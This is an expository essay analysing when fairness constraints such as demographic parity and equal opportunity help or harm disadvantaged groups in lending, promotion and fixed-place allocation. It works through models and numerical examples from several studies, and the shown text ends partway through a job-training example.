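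Without a fairness constraint, a bank would stop lending well before the peak. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, so it lends only to the top 20% of B, and B's mean score rises by 10.5. Past the peak, the gain falls back to 10.5 at a selection rate of 56%. A constraint that moves B's rate to between 20% and 56% therefore leaves B better off than having no constraint. Between 56% and 84%, the constraint does relative harm, meaning that B's mean score still rises, but by less than it would without the constraint. Above 84%, it does active harm, meaning that the mean score falls.

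The bank stops lending before loans start to lower borrowers' expected scores, because it needs a higher chance of repayment to profit than a borrower needs to gain on average. Liu and colleagues assume this throughout, on the grounds that a bank risks the whole loan to earn only the interest. Given that assumption, they prove that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score. The assumption fails for lenders who charge enough to profit from people who will probably default. With no fairness constraint, the simulated bank in Baumann and colleagues' work, which earned 7 on a repaid loan and lost 3 on a default, would lend to all 100 people in B and lower their mean score by 6. A constraint that reduced B's approvals might then help B.

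### How far a constraint pushes

Adding a group A to the example shows what a constraint does. Group A has 400 applicants, of whom 280 have a 90% chance of repaying and 120 have a 50% chance. With no constraint, the bank approves 70% of A and 20% of B. The constraint requires the bank to reduce the gap in selection rates to some tolerance. The bank may use group membership to do this, and it chooses the way that costs it least.

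| Tolerance | Approved in A | Approved in B | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70% | 20% | +10.5 |
| 20 points | 70% | 50% | +12.75 |
| 14 points | 70% | 56% | +10.5 |
| 0 | 70% | 70% | +5.25 |

A tolerance of 20 points is best for B. Exact parity gives B three and a half times as many loans as no constraint, but half the improvement in its scores. Hu and Chen showed that a stricter constraint can reduce a group's approvals. Here, tightening the tolerance from 20 points to exact parity leaves B worse off even though it receives more approvals.

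The size of group A also matters, because the bank weighs the profit it would give up by refusing people in A against its losses on extra loans in B. If A had 200 applicants with the same mix, exact parity would put both groups at a 50% approval rate, where B's mean score peaks. If A had fewer than 100, the bank would cut A's rate to 20% and leave B's unchanged. B's approval rate rises most when A is large and creditworthy. If all 400 people in A had a 90% chance of repaying, the bank would approve everyone in both groups, and B's mean score would fall by 6.

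Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that approving B at the rate the unconstrained bank uses for A would lower B's average score. Then demographic parity actively harms B whenever B is a small enough share of the population. This result is uncomfortable because minorities with low scores are the groups people most often want such a constraint to help.

Equal opportunity is often the more cautious constraint, but not always. With 400 applicants in A, the cheapest rule with equal true positive rates approves 50% of B, and B's mean rises by the full 12.75 points, compared with 5.25 under demographic parity. With 500 applicants in A, the cheapest such rule approves about 75% of B, and B's mean rises by only 3.2 points, compared with 5.25 under demographic parity. Liu and colleagues conclude that no general rule determines which constraint is better for the disadvantaged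 group. They prove that equal opportunity is safer when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, B's is shifted downwards, and the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score.

Equal opportunity can also fail by approving too few people. Suppose group B has 40 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and 60 with a 10% chance, while group A has 50 with a 90% chance and 50 with a 60% chance. The same bank approves 40 people in B and 50 in A. B has the lower selection rate but the higher true positive rate, 86% against 60%, because most of the people in B who would repay are among the 40 approved. The bank can equalise the true positive rates at the lowest cost by refusing 12 of those 40, which cuts the rise in B's mean score from 21 points to 14.7. Liu and colleagues trace this harm to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity can't cause it when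 B has the lower selection rate.

They then tried the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with separate repayment rates for Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity left that average about the same as the unconstrained bank did. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither constraint did active harm. That bank needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so its lending rate starts further below the peak and it loses more on each risky loan it adds.

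### The same question with trained models

Liu and colleagues computed the best thresholds directly. In *Not So Fair*, Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary machine learning models trained with standard fairness software would cause the same kind of harm. They used the 2003 scores to generate 100,000 simulated applicants, 12% of them Black and 88% white, each with a credit score, a race and a record of repaying or defaulting. They trained four types of model under five constraints and kept Liu and colleagues' credit score changes of +75 points for repaying and −150 for defaulting.

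As intended, the software cut the gap in selection rates from 49.4 percentage points to 0.45 when it applied demographic parity to a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. Overall accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 84.7%.

*Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts*, an earlier study by much the same team (Jorgensen, Black and colleagues), gives the average change in score for each group with the decision tree.

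| Constraint | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6.26 | +39.28 |
| Demographic parity | −38.36 | +39.52 |
| Equal opportunity | −14.11 | +39.64 |
| Predictive equality | −4.46 | +39.52 |
| Error-rate parity | −4.17 | +38.22 |
| Equal overall accuracy | +6.26 | +36.87 |

(Both studies call the last constraint "error rate parity". It asks only that the model make mistakes equally often in each group, which is a different requirement from error-rate parity as defined earlier.)

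Four of the five constraints turned a small average gain for Black applicants into a loss. Together, the selection rates and score changes in the two studies imply that demographic parity raised approvals from about 30 to about 78 in every 100 Black applicants. Of those 48 extra borrowers, roughly 12 repaid and 36 defaulted.

Requiring equal accuracy seems to have narrowed the gap between groups by levelling down. In the 2023 results, it cut the decision tree's overall accuracy by 2.9 points. If all the extra mistakes fell on white applicants, their error rate rose by about 3.3 points, which would shrink the original 4.45-point gap to about 1.2. The researchers measured a remaining gap of 1.16, so the model probably treated Black applicants as before and made more mistakes about white applicants.

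### Why the harm came so easily

These results look worse for fairness constraints than those of Liu and colleagues, who found that equal opportunity did about as well as no constraint for Black borrowers. Jorgensen and colleagues attribute such differences to using actual models and software, but the lender's starting point seems to explain them better.

An ordinary classifier is trained to make as few mistakes as possible, so it predicts repayment for anyone more likely than not to repay. A bank that followed its predictions would lend to people with a 55% chance of repaying, and a loan lowers such a person's credit score by 26 points on average. The unconstrained model is therefore already past the peak of the outcome curve for Black applicants, so any constraint that adds riskier borrowers makes their average outcome worse. A bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment can lend to more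 people before it does harm.

The changes to the assumed penalties fit this explanation. Jorgensen and colleagues also drew each borrower's change in score at random around different averages.

| Average gain, average loss | Chance of repaying at which a loan starts to help | Result for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| +75, −150 | 67% | Demographic parity worst, then equal opportunity; equal accuracy about the same as no constraint |
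| +100, −100 | 50% | Only demographic parity lowers the average score; three other constraints still do worse than no constraint |
| +150, −75 | 33% | Much smaller differences, but demographic parity is still worst |

If borrowers gain as much from repaying a loan as they lose from defaulting, they break even at a 50% chance of repayment. The classifier uses the same threshold, so the unconstrained model already gives borrowers the greatest total benefit, and no constraint can improve on it. If repayment counts for twice as much as default, the break-even chance falls to one third, and a constraint can help somewhat by approving more borrowers. Demographic parity approves too many, since only about a quarter of the extra borrowers repay.

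One of the four model types, naive Bayes, started on the other side of the peak. This simple classifier, which treats each feature as separate evidence, approved almost no Black applicants without a fairness constraint, so their average score didn't change. Equal opportunity raised that average by 7.49 points with one of the two training algorithms in the 2022 study and lowered it by 16.86 with the other. Knowing which metric the bank had chosen was therefore not enough to predict whether the constraint would help.

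Jorgensen and colleagues also varied the share of Black applicants, setting it at 12%, 50% or 88%. Although they conclude that this made little difference overall, most of the harm from the constraints faded as the Black share grew, and when Black applicants were the majority, the constrained models did about as well for them as the unconstrained one. Liu and colleagues' result about group size predicts this, because a lender whose applicants are mostly Black can close the gap more cheaply by refusing white applicants.

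### Refusal has a price too

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that a refused applicant's score stays the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application may lower the score slightly, but consider this effect small compared with that of a default. *FairSense* (2025) points out that a refused applicant may apply elsewhere, and that each application can add another credit check that lowers the score further.

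Valdrighi and colleagues simulate a 50-point penalty for each refusal. Applying that penalty to the 100 people in group B reverses the conclusion.

| Approved in B | Change in mean score, refusal costs nothing | Change in mean score, refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | −29.5 |
| 50 | +12.75 | −12.25 |
| 70 | +5.25 | −9.75 |
| 100 | −6 | −6 |

A loan now leaves someone better off than a refusal if their chance of repaying is above 44%, as everyone's in the group is. Approving all 100 is the best the bank can do for B, although it still does active harm by the definition above. With a smaller penalty of 5 points, the break-even chance would be 64%, close to the 67% with no penalty, and approving half the group would again be best. So this objection is strong only if a refusal does lasting damage.

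A loan might help the borrower in ways that a credit score doesn't record. In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) describe a bank that lends only to the wealthy because they are the most likely to repay. The bank's decisions are accurate, but people from poorer families never get the loan that would let them start a business. Schwöbel and Remmers accept that demographic parity can leave a borrower with a debt they can't pay and a worse credit record, but they think that "more often than not" an opportunity is hugely beneficial to the person who gets it. They offer no data for this claim, and whether it holds for loans depends on who gets the extra loans. It is hard to believe for the 48 extra borrowers in the decision tree example, because three-quarters of them defaulted.

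### Borrowers who are better than they look

A bank may also systematically score the disadvantaged group's members too low. Liu and colleagues prove that it then approves fewer of them than it would with accurate scores, both with no constraint and under demographic parity. The bank therefore starts further below the approval rate that would most improve the group's average credit score, so a fairness constraint can raise approvals by more and still help the group.

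Suppose the 30 middle applicants in B really have an 85% chance of repaying, but the bank's records show 70%, so it still approves only the top 20. A loan would raise each of the 30 people's scores by 41 points on average, instead of the 7.5 expected at a 70% chance of repaying. If exact parity with A pushes B's selection rate to 70%, B's mean score rises by 15.4 points, compared with 10.5 without the constraint. With accurate records, the same constraint did relative harm. The range of selection rates that raise B's mean more than the unconstrained bank does grows from 20–56% to 20–83%, and even approving all 100 people would raise the mean.

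This is a good argument for a constraint when someone has shown that the scores underestimate a particular group. Without that evidence, it could count for or against a constraint, because a bank that overestimates a group is already lending to people it should refuse. An auditor could check whether borrowers in the group repay more often than others with the same score. In the 2003 data, repayment rates at a given score differed by race, and Liu and colleagues note that mismeasured scores could be the reason.

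### Where the numbers come from

The figures of +75 and −150 are assumptions that Liu and colleagues chose for their simulation. Jorgensen and colleagues reused them, and Valdrighi and colleagues use them as one of their settings. All three studies are also based on the same 2003 credit scores. Their agreement shows that the mechanism holds across different methods, but it is not independent evidence that real borrowers are harmed.

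The repayment rates are also a rough substitute. The data record whether people fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months, not whether they would have repaid an extra loan from a bank that had turned them down. Another loan could be too much for someone who is just managing their existing debts, while a person who missed a phone bill might still keep up with a mortgage.

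The average also hides differences within the group. When the bank approves all 100 people in group B, the mean score falls by 6 points, but 64 people gain 75 points and 36 lose 150. By this measure, most of the group are better off than if the bank had refused them. Whether approval harms the group overall depends on how bad a default is compared with how good a repaid loan is. Averaging the score changes assumes that a default is twice as bad as a repaid loan is good, but a 150-point drop might prevent one person from getting a mortgage and make no practical difference to another. Liu and colleagues name the spread of outcomes within a group as a subject for future work.

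For these reasons I wouldn't treat −38 points as an estimate of what demographic parity does to Black borrowers.

 The studies are better evidence about direction, since demographic parity came last under all three sets of penalties.

### When lending more also pays the lender

Most work on delayed impact warns that a fairness constraint may harm the group it is meant to help. Valdrighi and colleagues instead asked whether a lender that ignores fairness can end up worse off along with its applicants. In their model, the lender chooses thresholds by weighing its own losses against fairness. Its decisions change people's scores, everyone applies again, and the lender uses the same thresholds on the new scores.

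The answer depends on applicants at the lender's break-even point. Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so that it breaks even on an applicant with an 83% chance of repaying. If she repays, her score rises, and her chance of repaying the next loan might be 90%, which gives that loan an expected profit of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If she defaults, the lender turns her down next time and loses nothing more. Approving her today therefore gives the lender an expected profit of 0.83 × 0.4, or about 0.33, in the next round. If the lender refuses her today, her score can't rise, and its expected profit from her in the next round is still zero.

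Valdrighi and colleagues analyse the case where this gain exists and fairness means reducing the worse-off group's costs. They prove that if the lender gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer choice of thresholds would do at least as well for both the lender and that group in the next round, and better for one of them.

In a simulation of 500,000 applicants drawn from the 2003 scores, a default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. The smallest weight on fairness that avoids this criticism lowered the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 and left the threshold for white applicants unchanged.

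| Points gained by repaying | Threshold for Black applicants |
|---|---|
| 37.5 | about 620 |
| 75 | about 580 |
| 150 | about 550 |

The result depends on which definition of fairness the lender uses. If the lender tries to shrink the gap between the groups, as demographic parity does, it also raises the threshold for white applicants, from around 600 to 700 at one point in the simulation. White applicants are 88% of the pool, and the profit lost on them outweighs the gain from Black applicants. The lender then does best in the next round by giving fairness no weight.

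This supports a modest loosening of credit, but the comparison counts only the lender's losses in the next round. It omits losses on the first round of loans, which are negligible for applicants at the break-even point but may not be for a threshold 75 points lower. It also counts a policy as fairer if it refuses fewer people, whatever happens to the scores of those it approves. The first extra borrowers do gain on average, because the lender breaks even at an 83% chance of repayment and borrowers break even at 67%. If repaying adds only 37.5 points, though, borrowers break even at 80%, which leaves almost no room to lower the threshold and still help them.

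The paper also finds that some common measures improve because people have been harmed. A lender that judges itself by accuracy will be wrong half the time about an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying, whatever it predicts. If it approves her and she defaults, her chance of repaying might drop to 20%, and the lender can then refuse her and be right 80% of the time. In a simulation where scores could only fall, putting more weight on fairness made the lender more accurate in the next round while Black applicants became less likely to repay. A lender that counted only profits and losses on its loans saw no such improvement.

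A version of equal opportunity that penalises refusing people who would have repaid has the same defect. If refusals damage applicants' prospects more than defaults do, refusing more people can improve the measure in the next round, because fewer of those refused would still be able to repay.

### Beyond one round

Both models stop after one round of changes. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that designers usually review a system after a known period, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the bank's choices. *FairSense* describes how the effects could build up over repeated rounds. A bank meets demographic parity by approving more people in a group with lower scores, more of them default, and the group's scores drop. The bank then has to either approve even riskier applicants to maintain parity or let the gap in approval rates reopen.

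*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites work by Cohen and colleagues in which lending policies also change the demand for loans and the mix of applicants. In that work, fixed fairness constraints can have unintended effects on who benefits in the long run. But according to Liu and colleagues, Hu and Chen showed in a model of the labour market that a demographic parity constraint in temporary jobs can lead to lasting equality in permanent ones.

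### Outside lending

Favourable decisions harm their recipients much more often in some fields than in others. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of a treatment that does nothing for some patients but harms none, while untreated patients get worse. The outcome curve for such a treatment never turns down, and selecting more people is always better for the group. Real treatments have side effects, so the curve for a toxic drug would look more like the one for loans.

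University admission resembles lending in some ways. In Liu and colleagues' model, students' chance of succeeding at college depends on how well prepared they are, and their success or failure affects what happens to them afterwards. Liu and colleagues warn that a single score is unlikely to capture preparation well. Refused applicants also usually go elsewhere, so an admitted student's outcome should be compared with how that student would have done at another college.

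Schwöbel and Remmers consider the claim that quotas for company boards harm the women appointed under them. Colleagues may think less of a woman appointed under a quota, and if she is less qualified, she may be less likely to be reappointed. They reply that the second worry depends on there being hardly any qualified women to choose from. In the EU in 2019, 46% of women aged 30 to 34 had completed higher education, compared with 35% of men. A degree doesn't qualify anyone to run a company, but these figures make a severe shortage of qualified women less plausible. The first worry is harder to answer this way, because colleagues may discount a woman's ability however well qualified she is. But Schwöbel and Remmers note that women on boards can serve as role models and make other women more willing to compete for such jobs.

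## How firms and applicants respond to a constraint

A quota that encourages women to compete for board seats could also give them less reason to prepare. The calculations so far mostly leave out such responses. They treat applicants' qualifications and the firm's scores as fixed, although a firm decides how much to spend on its scores. When applicants and firms can adapt, a constraint may fail to help, or its benefits may last after it is removed. The result depends on a few assumptions about who adapts and how.

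### A stereotype that keeps itself true

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modelled employers who decide which workers to promote to a better job. Only trained workers can do the job well. The employer sees a test result and the worker's group, but not whether the worker trained. The two groups are equally able and face the same training costs.

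Suppose the cost of training is spread evenly across workers from $0 to $10,000, and the better job is worth $7,000 to anyone who gets it. Trained workers pass the test 70% of the time, untrained workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. The employer gains $2,000 by promoting a trained worker and loses $3,000 by promoting an untrained one.

The employer promotes group A workers whose results are unclear. Trained workers in the group are then certain of promotion and untrained ones have a 20% chance, so training is worth 80% of $7,000, or $5,600, and 56% of the group train. Out of 100 group A workers, 16.8 trained and 8.8 untrained workers get unclear results. Promoting them all earns the employer $33,600 from the trained workers and loses $26,400 on the untrained ones, so it is profitable.

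In group B the employer promotes only people who pass. Training raises a B worker's chance of promotion from zero to 70%, which is worth $4,900, so 49% train. Out of every hundred B workers, 14.7 trained and 10.2 untrained workers get unclear results. Promoting them all would earn $29,400 from the trained workers and lose $30,600 on the untrained ones, so the employer does better by refusing. Its beliefs about both groups are accurate, and the groups differ only because it treats them differently. One employer can't change this alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know whom they will work for.

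### Two outcomes of a hiring target

Now the law requires equal promotion rates. Group B makes up 5% of workers, so employers find it cheaper to promote more B workers than to promote fewer A workers. They start by promoting B workers with unclear results. This does not close the gap, because B has fewer trained workers than A, so employers also have to promote 14% of the B workers who fail.

That lowers the value of training to about $4,830, because an untrained B worker may now be promoted even after failing. The share who train drops from 49% to 48%. Employers then have to promote more of those who fail, which discourages training further. The process settles with 44% of B trained and employers promoting 21% of those who fail, an outcome Coate and Loury call "patronizing".

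The same target ends the stereotype if the job is worth $5,500 and an untrained worker costs the employer $2,000 instead of $3,000. Without a target, 44% of A workers and 38.5% of B workers train. Under the target, employers at first promote 9% of the B workers who fail, but training is worth about $4,010 to a B worker, up from $3,850. More B workers then train, so employers need to promote fewer who fail, and B's training rate rises to 44%.

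| | Job worth $7,000 | Job worth $5,500 |
|---|---|---|
| A workers who train | 56% | 44% |
| B workers who train, no target | 49% | 38.5% |
| B workers who train, with target | 44% | 44% |
| B workers promoted, no target | 34% | 27% |
| B workers promoted, with target | 65% | 55% |
| B workers promoted after the target ends | 34% | 55% |

The target raises B's selection rate in both cases. In the patronizing case, the average B worker is about $2,400 better off after subtracting training costs, but these gains last only as long as the target does. The target also makes employers' low opinion of B more accurate. Every B worker they promoted before the target was trained, but under the target only 68% are, compared with 86% of promoted A workers.

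Training costs the average worker $5,000 and is worth at most $5,600 in the first case and $4,400 in the second, so it can be worthwhile for that worker only in the first. Coate and Loury's rule of thumb is that a target will end the stereotype if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives, or if the test is a poor indicator of who trained.

They reason that a lower standard directly raises the share of a group that employers promote, but can also lower that share by reducing the number who train. If the first effect is always larger, two groups can have equal promotion rates only if they face equal standards, and equal standards lead to equal training. If the second effect can be larger, a strict standard with many trained workers and a lax one with few can produce the same promotion rate. Even when the target equalises employers' beliefs about the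 two groups, it may do so by lowering their opinion of group A, which can leave both groups worse off.

Coate and Loury generally prefer paying the workers. In the $7,000 case, a $150 bonus for each B worker who wins promotion would raise the share who train to just over 50%. Employers would then find it profitable to promote B workers with unclear results, 57% would train, and 56% would still train after the bonus ended. A small bonus to employers would also work, but one that more than covered the $3,000 loss would lead them to promote everyone in B, so nobody in B would have a reason to train. If employers promote nobody from B at the start, neither kind of bonus helps, and Coate and Loury think a target may be the only way to make progress.

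### Equal opportunity in the same model

These examples target demographic parity. Zhu (2023), in *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination*, proves that equal opportunity ends the discrimination in this model whether or not demographic parity would. In the $7,000 case, employers promote every trained A worker, so equal opportunity requires them to promote every trained B worker too. They can do this by promoting B workers with unclear results. They have no reason to promote anyone who failed, because everyone who failed is untrained. Training is then worth $5,600 to a B worker, 56% of B workers train, and employers would keep treating the groups alike if the rule ended.

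To enforce this, a regulator has to estimate true positive rates, which requires knowing how likely the employer thinks each worker is to be qualified. Coate and Loury assumed that outsiders couldn't check what an employer knew about each worker, so they ruled out the simplest remedy, making employers treat equal test results equally. Zhu points out that when a firm uses machine learning, its beliefs are predictions that a regulator can audit.

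An attribute-blind rule would therefore help B here, although it hurt both groups in earlier examples. The groups in those examples differed in their chances of repaying, whereas these groups start out the same and differ only in the treatment they expect.

Zhu's result guarantees equality but not a good outcome, since employers who distrust both groups equally also satisfy the constraint. The result also requires the test to work equally well in both groups. When it does, a trained worker's chance of promotion depends only on the employer's standard, so equal true positive rates imply equal standards and equal reasons to train.

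### The cheapest way to comply

A firm may also respond to a constraint by just finding the cheapest way to meet it. In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) studied when a bank that does this will hurt the group the regulator wants to help. They treat a fairness constraint as the regulator's guess about how much people value loans. Under what they call a welfare-equalising constraint, the regulator assigns a value to each loan, and the bank must equalise the average value the two groups receive, counting a refusal as zero.

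Counting every loan equally gives demographic parity, as with Valdrighi and colleagues' costs. Counting only repaid loans and dividing each group's average by its base rate gives equal opportunity.

Problems arise when the guess is wrong. Suppose a bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends to people whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Groups A and B each have 21 applicants. In A, 14 have a 75% chance of repaying and 7 have a 25% chance. In B, 7 are certain to repay and 14 are certain to default. The bank lends to 14 people in A and 7 in B.

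If everyone values a loan equally, B is worse off. But A is worse off by the standard of equal opportunity, because the bank approves all of B's applicants who would repay and only six-sevenths of A's. The cheapest way for the bank to comply is to refuse one of the seven applicants in B who would repay, which harms B. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of harm in their credit model.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the constraint is safe for the worse-off group if the group the regulator considers worse off under the unconstrained model is also worse off by people's true values, even if the regulator is wrong about everything else. The bank's profit from each group, plotted against the welfare the regulator thinks the group receives, has a single peak at the level the unconstrained bank chooses. If the bank must give both groups the same level, its most profitable choice lies between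 the two peaks, which raises the worse-off group's level and lowers the better-off group's. Everyone in the worse-off group who already had a loan keeps it.

They also give a numerical test. If each group's true welfare is within a factor of *k* of the regulator's guess, above or below, the constraint is safe when the guessed welfare of one group is more than *k*² times the other's. A regulator whose guesses might be off by a factor of 1.5 would need a ratio above 2.25.

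The guarantee requires an attribute-aware rule, as does the similar guarantee from Yang and colleagues. It also assumes that a loan benefits every type of borrower on average. The outcome curve is a counterexample to the paper's statement that this second assumption can be dropped. In that example, group B started behind A in both loans and credit-score gains, yet exact parity halved B's average gain.

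### When the firm decides how much to learn

The bank in that proof also has fixed information about its applicants. In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) let the firm choose how much effort to put into telling good applicants from bad ones, for example by collecting data or improving its model. They conclude that requiring equal opportunity reduces this effort, sometimes by enough to hurt both groups.

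With no effort, the scores of good and bad applicants are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. With effort *s*, bad applicants in the better-understood group score between 0 and 1 − *s*, and good ones between *s* and 1. The same effort leaves more overlap between the scores of good and bad applicants in the protected group. In the example below, its bad applicants score between 0 and 1 − 0.8*s*, and its good ones between 0.8*s* and 1.

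Suppose the groups are the same size and half the applicants in each are good. The firm gains 2 from a good applicant and loses 3 from a bad one, and effort costs 1.56*s*/(1 − *s*) for each pair of applicants, one from each group. The paper's formulas then give these results.

| Rule | Effort | Good applicants accepted, other group | Good applicants accepted, protected group | Bad applicants accepted, protected group |
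|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, a threshold for each group | 0.49 | 98% | 65% | 0% |
| One threshold for everyone | 0.37 | 59% | 53% | 11% |
| Equal opportunity, effort kept at 0.37 | 0.37 | 59% | 59% | 17% |
| Equal opportunity, firm chooses effort | 0.24 | 32% | 32% | 8% |

Fu and colleagues compare equal opportunity with a single threshold, which is roughly what US law requires. If the firm's effort didn't change, equal opportunity would raise the protected group's true positive rate from 53% to 59%. But the firm responds by cutting its effort by about a third. This makes it worse at telling applicants apart, so it raises both thresholds, and both groups end up with a true positive rate of 32%.

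A firm gains less from effort to improve its scores under equal opportunity, because it must accept the same share of good applicants from each group. If better scores let it accept more good applicants from outside the protected group, it must also accept more from the protected group, where good applicants are harder to tell from bad ones. It therefore accepts more bad applicants too, which offsets some of the gain from better scores. Fu and colleagues compare this to a tax on learning.

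The harm depends on how much a bad applicant costs the firm. If that cost were 2.2 instead of 3, equal opportunity would raise the protected group's rate from 76% under a single threshold to 77%, and lower the other group's from 90% to 77%. Fu and colleagues prove that the protected group is worse off when the expected loss from its bad applicants is large enough compared with the expected gain from its good ones.

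In the example, the protected group is also worse off under equal opportunity than under the unconstrained rule, at 32% compared with 65%. The guarantees for attribute-aware rules don't prevent this, because they compare rules that use the same information.

### Does a constraint encourage better data?

Fu and colleagues present their result as a reply to Hardt and colleagues, who expected equal opportunity to encourage better models. But the firm in Fu and colleagues' model can only pay for general effort, not for better data on the protected group alone, and general effort always does more for the group the firm already understands better.

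Their formulas suggest that Hardt and colleagues were partly right. At the effort of 0.37 in the table, making effort slightly more effective for the protected group is worth about 14% more to the firm under equal opportunity than under a single threshold. In the example, the cut in general effort outweighs this added value, because a firm that makes little effort gains little from making it more effective. A bank that can cheaply collect rent payments or other records for the protected group might still respond as Hardt and colleagues hoped.

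Fu and colleagues assume that models work less well for protected groups. To support this, they trained several models on 3,776 loan applications from Prosper, a crowdfunding platform. The best model was 73% accurate for men and 65% for women. This is evidence of unequal accuracy, but it doesn't show how a lender would respond to a constraint.

They also consider whether approving more people now would produce better data later. In a two-period version, more approvals in the first period improve the firm's scores in the second. But in a risky market, stricter constraints lower effort in both periods, and the firm accepts fewer protected applicants. The constraint would produce the extra data only if it raised approvals in the first place.

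In another extension, equal opportunity encourages the protected group to improve until both groups have the same share of good applicants. Fu and colleagues prove that the firm still makes less effort than under a single threshold. They do not prove that the protected group is still worse off. With more good applicants, it could receive more approvals even from a less accurate firm.

### A temporary constraint with lasting effects

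In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) reach a much more hopeful conclusion about demographic parity. They apply the constraint only to entry-level jobs and let firms hire whomever they like for permanent ones. Under their assumptions, the two groups end up equal and the constraint becomes unnecessary.

They assume that both groups are equally able but that education costs more for a group with a worse reputation. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have done well at work, and the higher cost represents the group's poorer access to resources. Firms see how much education each applicant has, and more education makes an applicant more likely to be qualified.

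If firms set the same education requirement for everyone, members of the disadvantaged group need more ability to meet it, because each year of education costs them more. Firms hire fewer of them, so fewer build a good record, and education stays expensive for the next generation. A rule that treats equally educated applicants the same therefore preserves the inequality between the groups.

Under demographic parity, firms hire the same share of each group and set a lower education requirement for the disadvantaged group. The people they hire from each group are then equally able. In the permanent market, firms judge everyone by the same standard, their record at work. As more members of the disadvantaged group do well, the group's reputation improves, education becomes easier to obtain, and the next generation is better qualified.

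A simplified version of the model shows how the gap closes. Suppose the share of each generation that does well is 20 percentage points plus half the previous generation's share. A group at 40% stays there, while a group at 20% rises to 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%. Both groups follow the same formula because the constraint gives them the same access to jobs. Hu and Chen state that their full model has a single stable outcome, and the closing of the gap depends heavily on this. If reputation mattered little at low levels and a great deal in the middle, two groups following the same formula could settle at different levels.

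Hu and Chen also prove that if firms have unlimited demand for skilled workers, this outcome Pareto-dominates the ones that arise under blind hiring or statistical discrimination. Some members of the advantaged group lose their entry-level places, but Hu and Chen argue that these workers wouldn't have got skilled permanent jobs anyway. The comparison covers only final outcomes, not what people gain or lose along the way.

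Under the same constraint, equal selection rates, Coate and Loury's employers can end up patronizing B. The main difference is whether someone can get the job without preparing for it. Coate and Loury's employers can't see who trained, so they may meet the target by promoting people who failed the test. Hu and Chen's firms can see education, so applicants have to meet the education requirement even if it is lowered. Their workers also have a reason to perform well once hired, because permanent jobs depend on it. This suggests that a target is safer at the start of a career, with no targets for later promotions, than at the last promotion, after which workers have nothing left to compete for.

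### Which response is more likely?

These papers mostly prove what would happen under their assumptions and offer little evidence about which assumptions fit real employers. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, studied Coate and Loury's two outcomes in a laboratory experiment. Such an experiment can test whether people in the roles of employer and worker respond to incentives as the theory predicts. But the experimenters choose how much the job is worth, what training costs and how accurate the test is, and these quantities determine which outcome the theory predicts. Someone would have to measure them in a real labour market to know which outcome the theory predicts there.

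An employer under a target could check its own records for signs of the patronizing outcome. Promoted B workers are less likely than promoted A workers to be trained, and in the $7,000 example this gap lasts as long as the target does. In the $5,500 example, it shrinks with each new group of workers. A gap in job performance just after a target begins is therefore weak evidence against the target, but a gap that has not narrowed after several years would be a reason to pay for training instead.

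## Allocating a fixed number of places: job programmes, health care and admissions

Job centres, clinics and colleges have a fixed number of places, whereas the employers in Coate and Loury's model and most of the lenders above could promote or lend to as many people as they liked. A job centre with 40 training places will usually fill all 40, so a fairness constraint can only change who gets them.

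### When every place goes to someone

Suppose groups A and B make up shares *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> of the applicants and have selection rates *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>. If there are places for a share *c* of all applicants, and every place goes to someone, then

*w*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub> = *c*.

One group's selection rate can fall only if the other's rises. This rules out the harm that Hu and Chen found, in which a stricter constraint cost both groups approvals. Demographic parity also becomes simple. Both rates must equal *c*, so the group that started with the lower rate always gains places. (The protection disappears if an organisation can meet the constraint by leaving places empty.)

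But a group can gain places and still be worse off if the places go to members who benefit little from them. Both groups can even end up worse off when places are allocated this way. The selection rate is therefore a poorer measure of welfare when the number of places is fixed than it was for job offers, and it matters more which members of each group get places and how much they benefit.

### Need, risk and benefit

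A person's need is how badly off they are, for example how ill. Their risk is the chance that something bad will happen to them without help, such as staying out of work for a year. Their benefit is the amount by which help would lower that risk. Agencies usually predict risk, because they have records of what happened to people. Benefit is much harder to estimate, because no record shows what would have happened to the same person with different help.

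Suppose a job centre has 40 training places for 100 men and 100 women. In each group, 20 people have an 80% risk of long-term unemployment, 30 have a 60% risk and 50 have a 20% risk. Without training, 44 men and 44 women will stay unemployed. Training lowers the risk of people at 80% by only 5 percentage points, perhaps because poor health keeps them out of work. Among people at 60%, it lowers men's risk by 20 points and women's by 30. It does not help the people at 20% risk.

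| Who gets the 40 places | Selection rates (men, women) | True positive rates (men, women) | Still unemployed (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 men and 20 women at 80% risk | 20%, 20% | 36%, 36% | 43, 43 |
| 20 men and 20 women at 60% risk | 20%, 20% | 27%, 27% | 40, 38 |
| 10 men and 30 women at 60% risk | 10%, 30% | 14%, 41% | 42, 35 |

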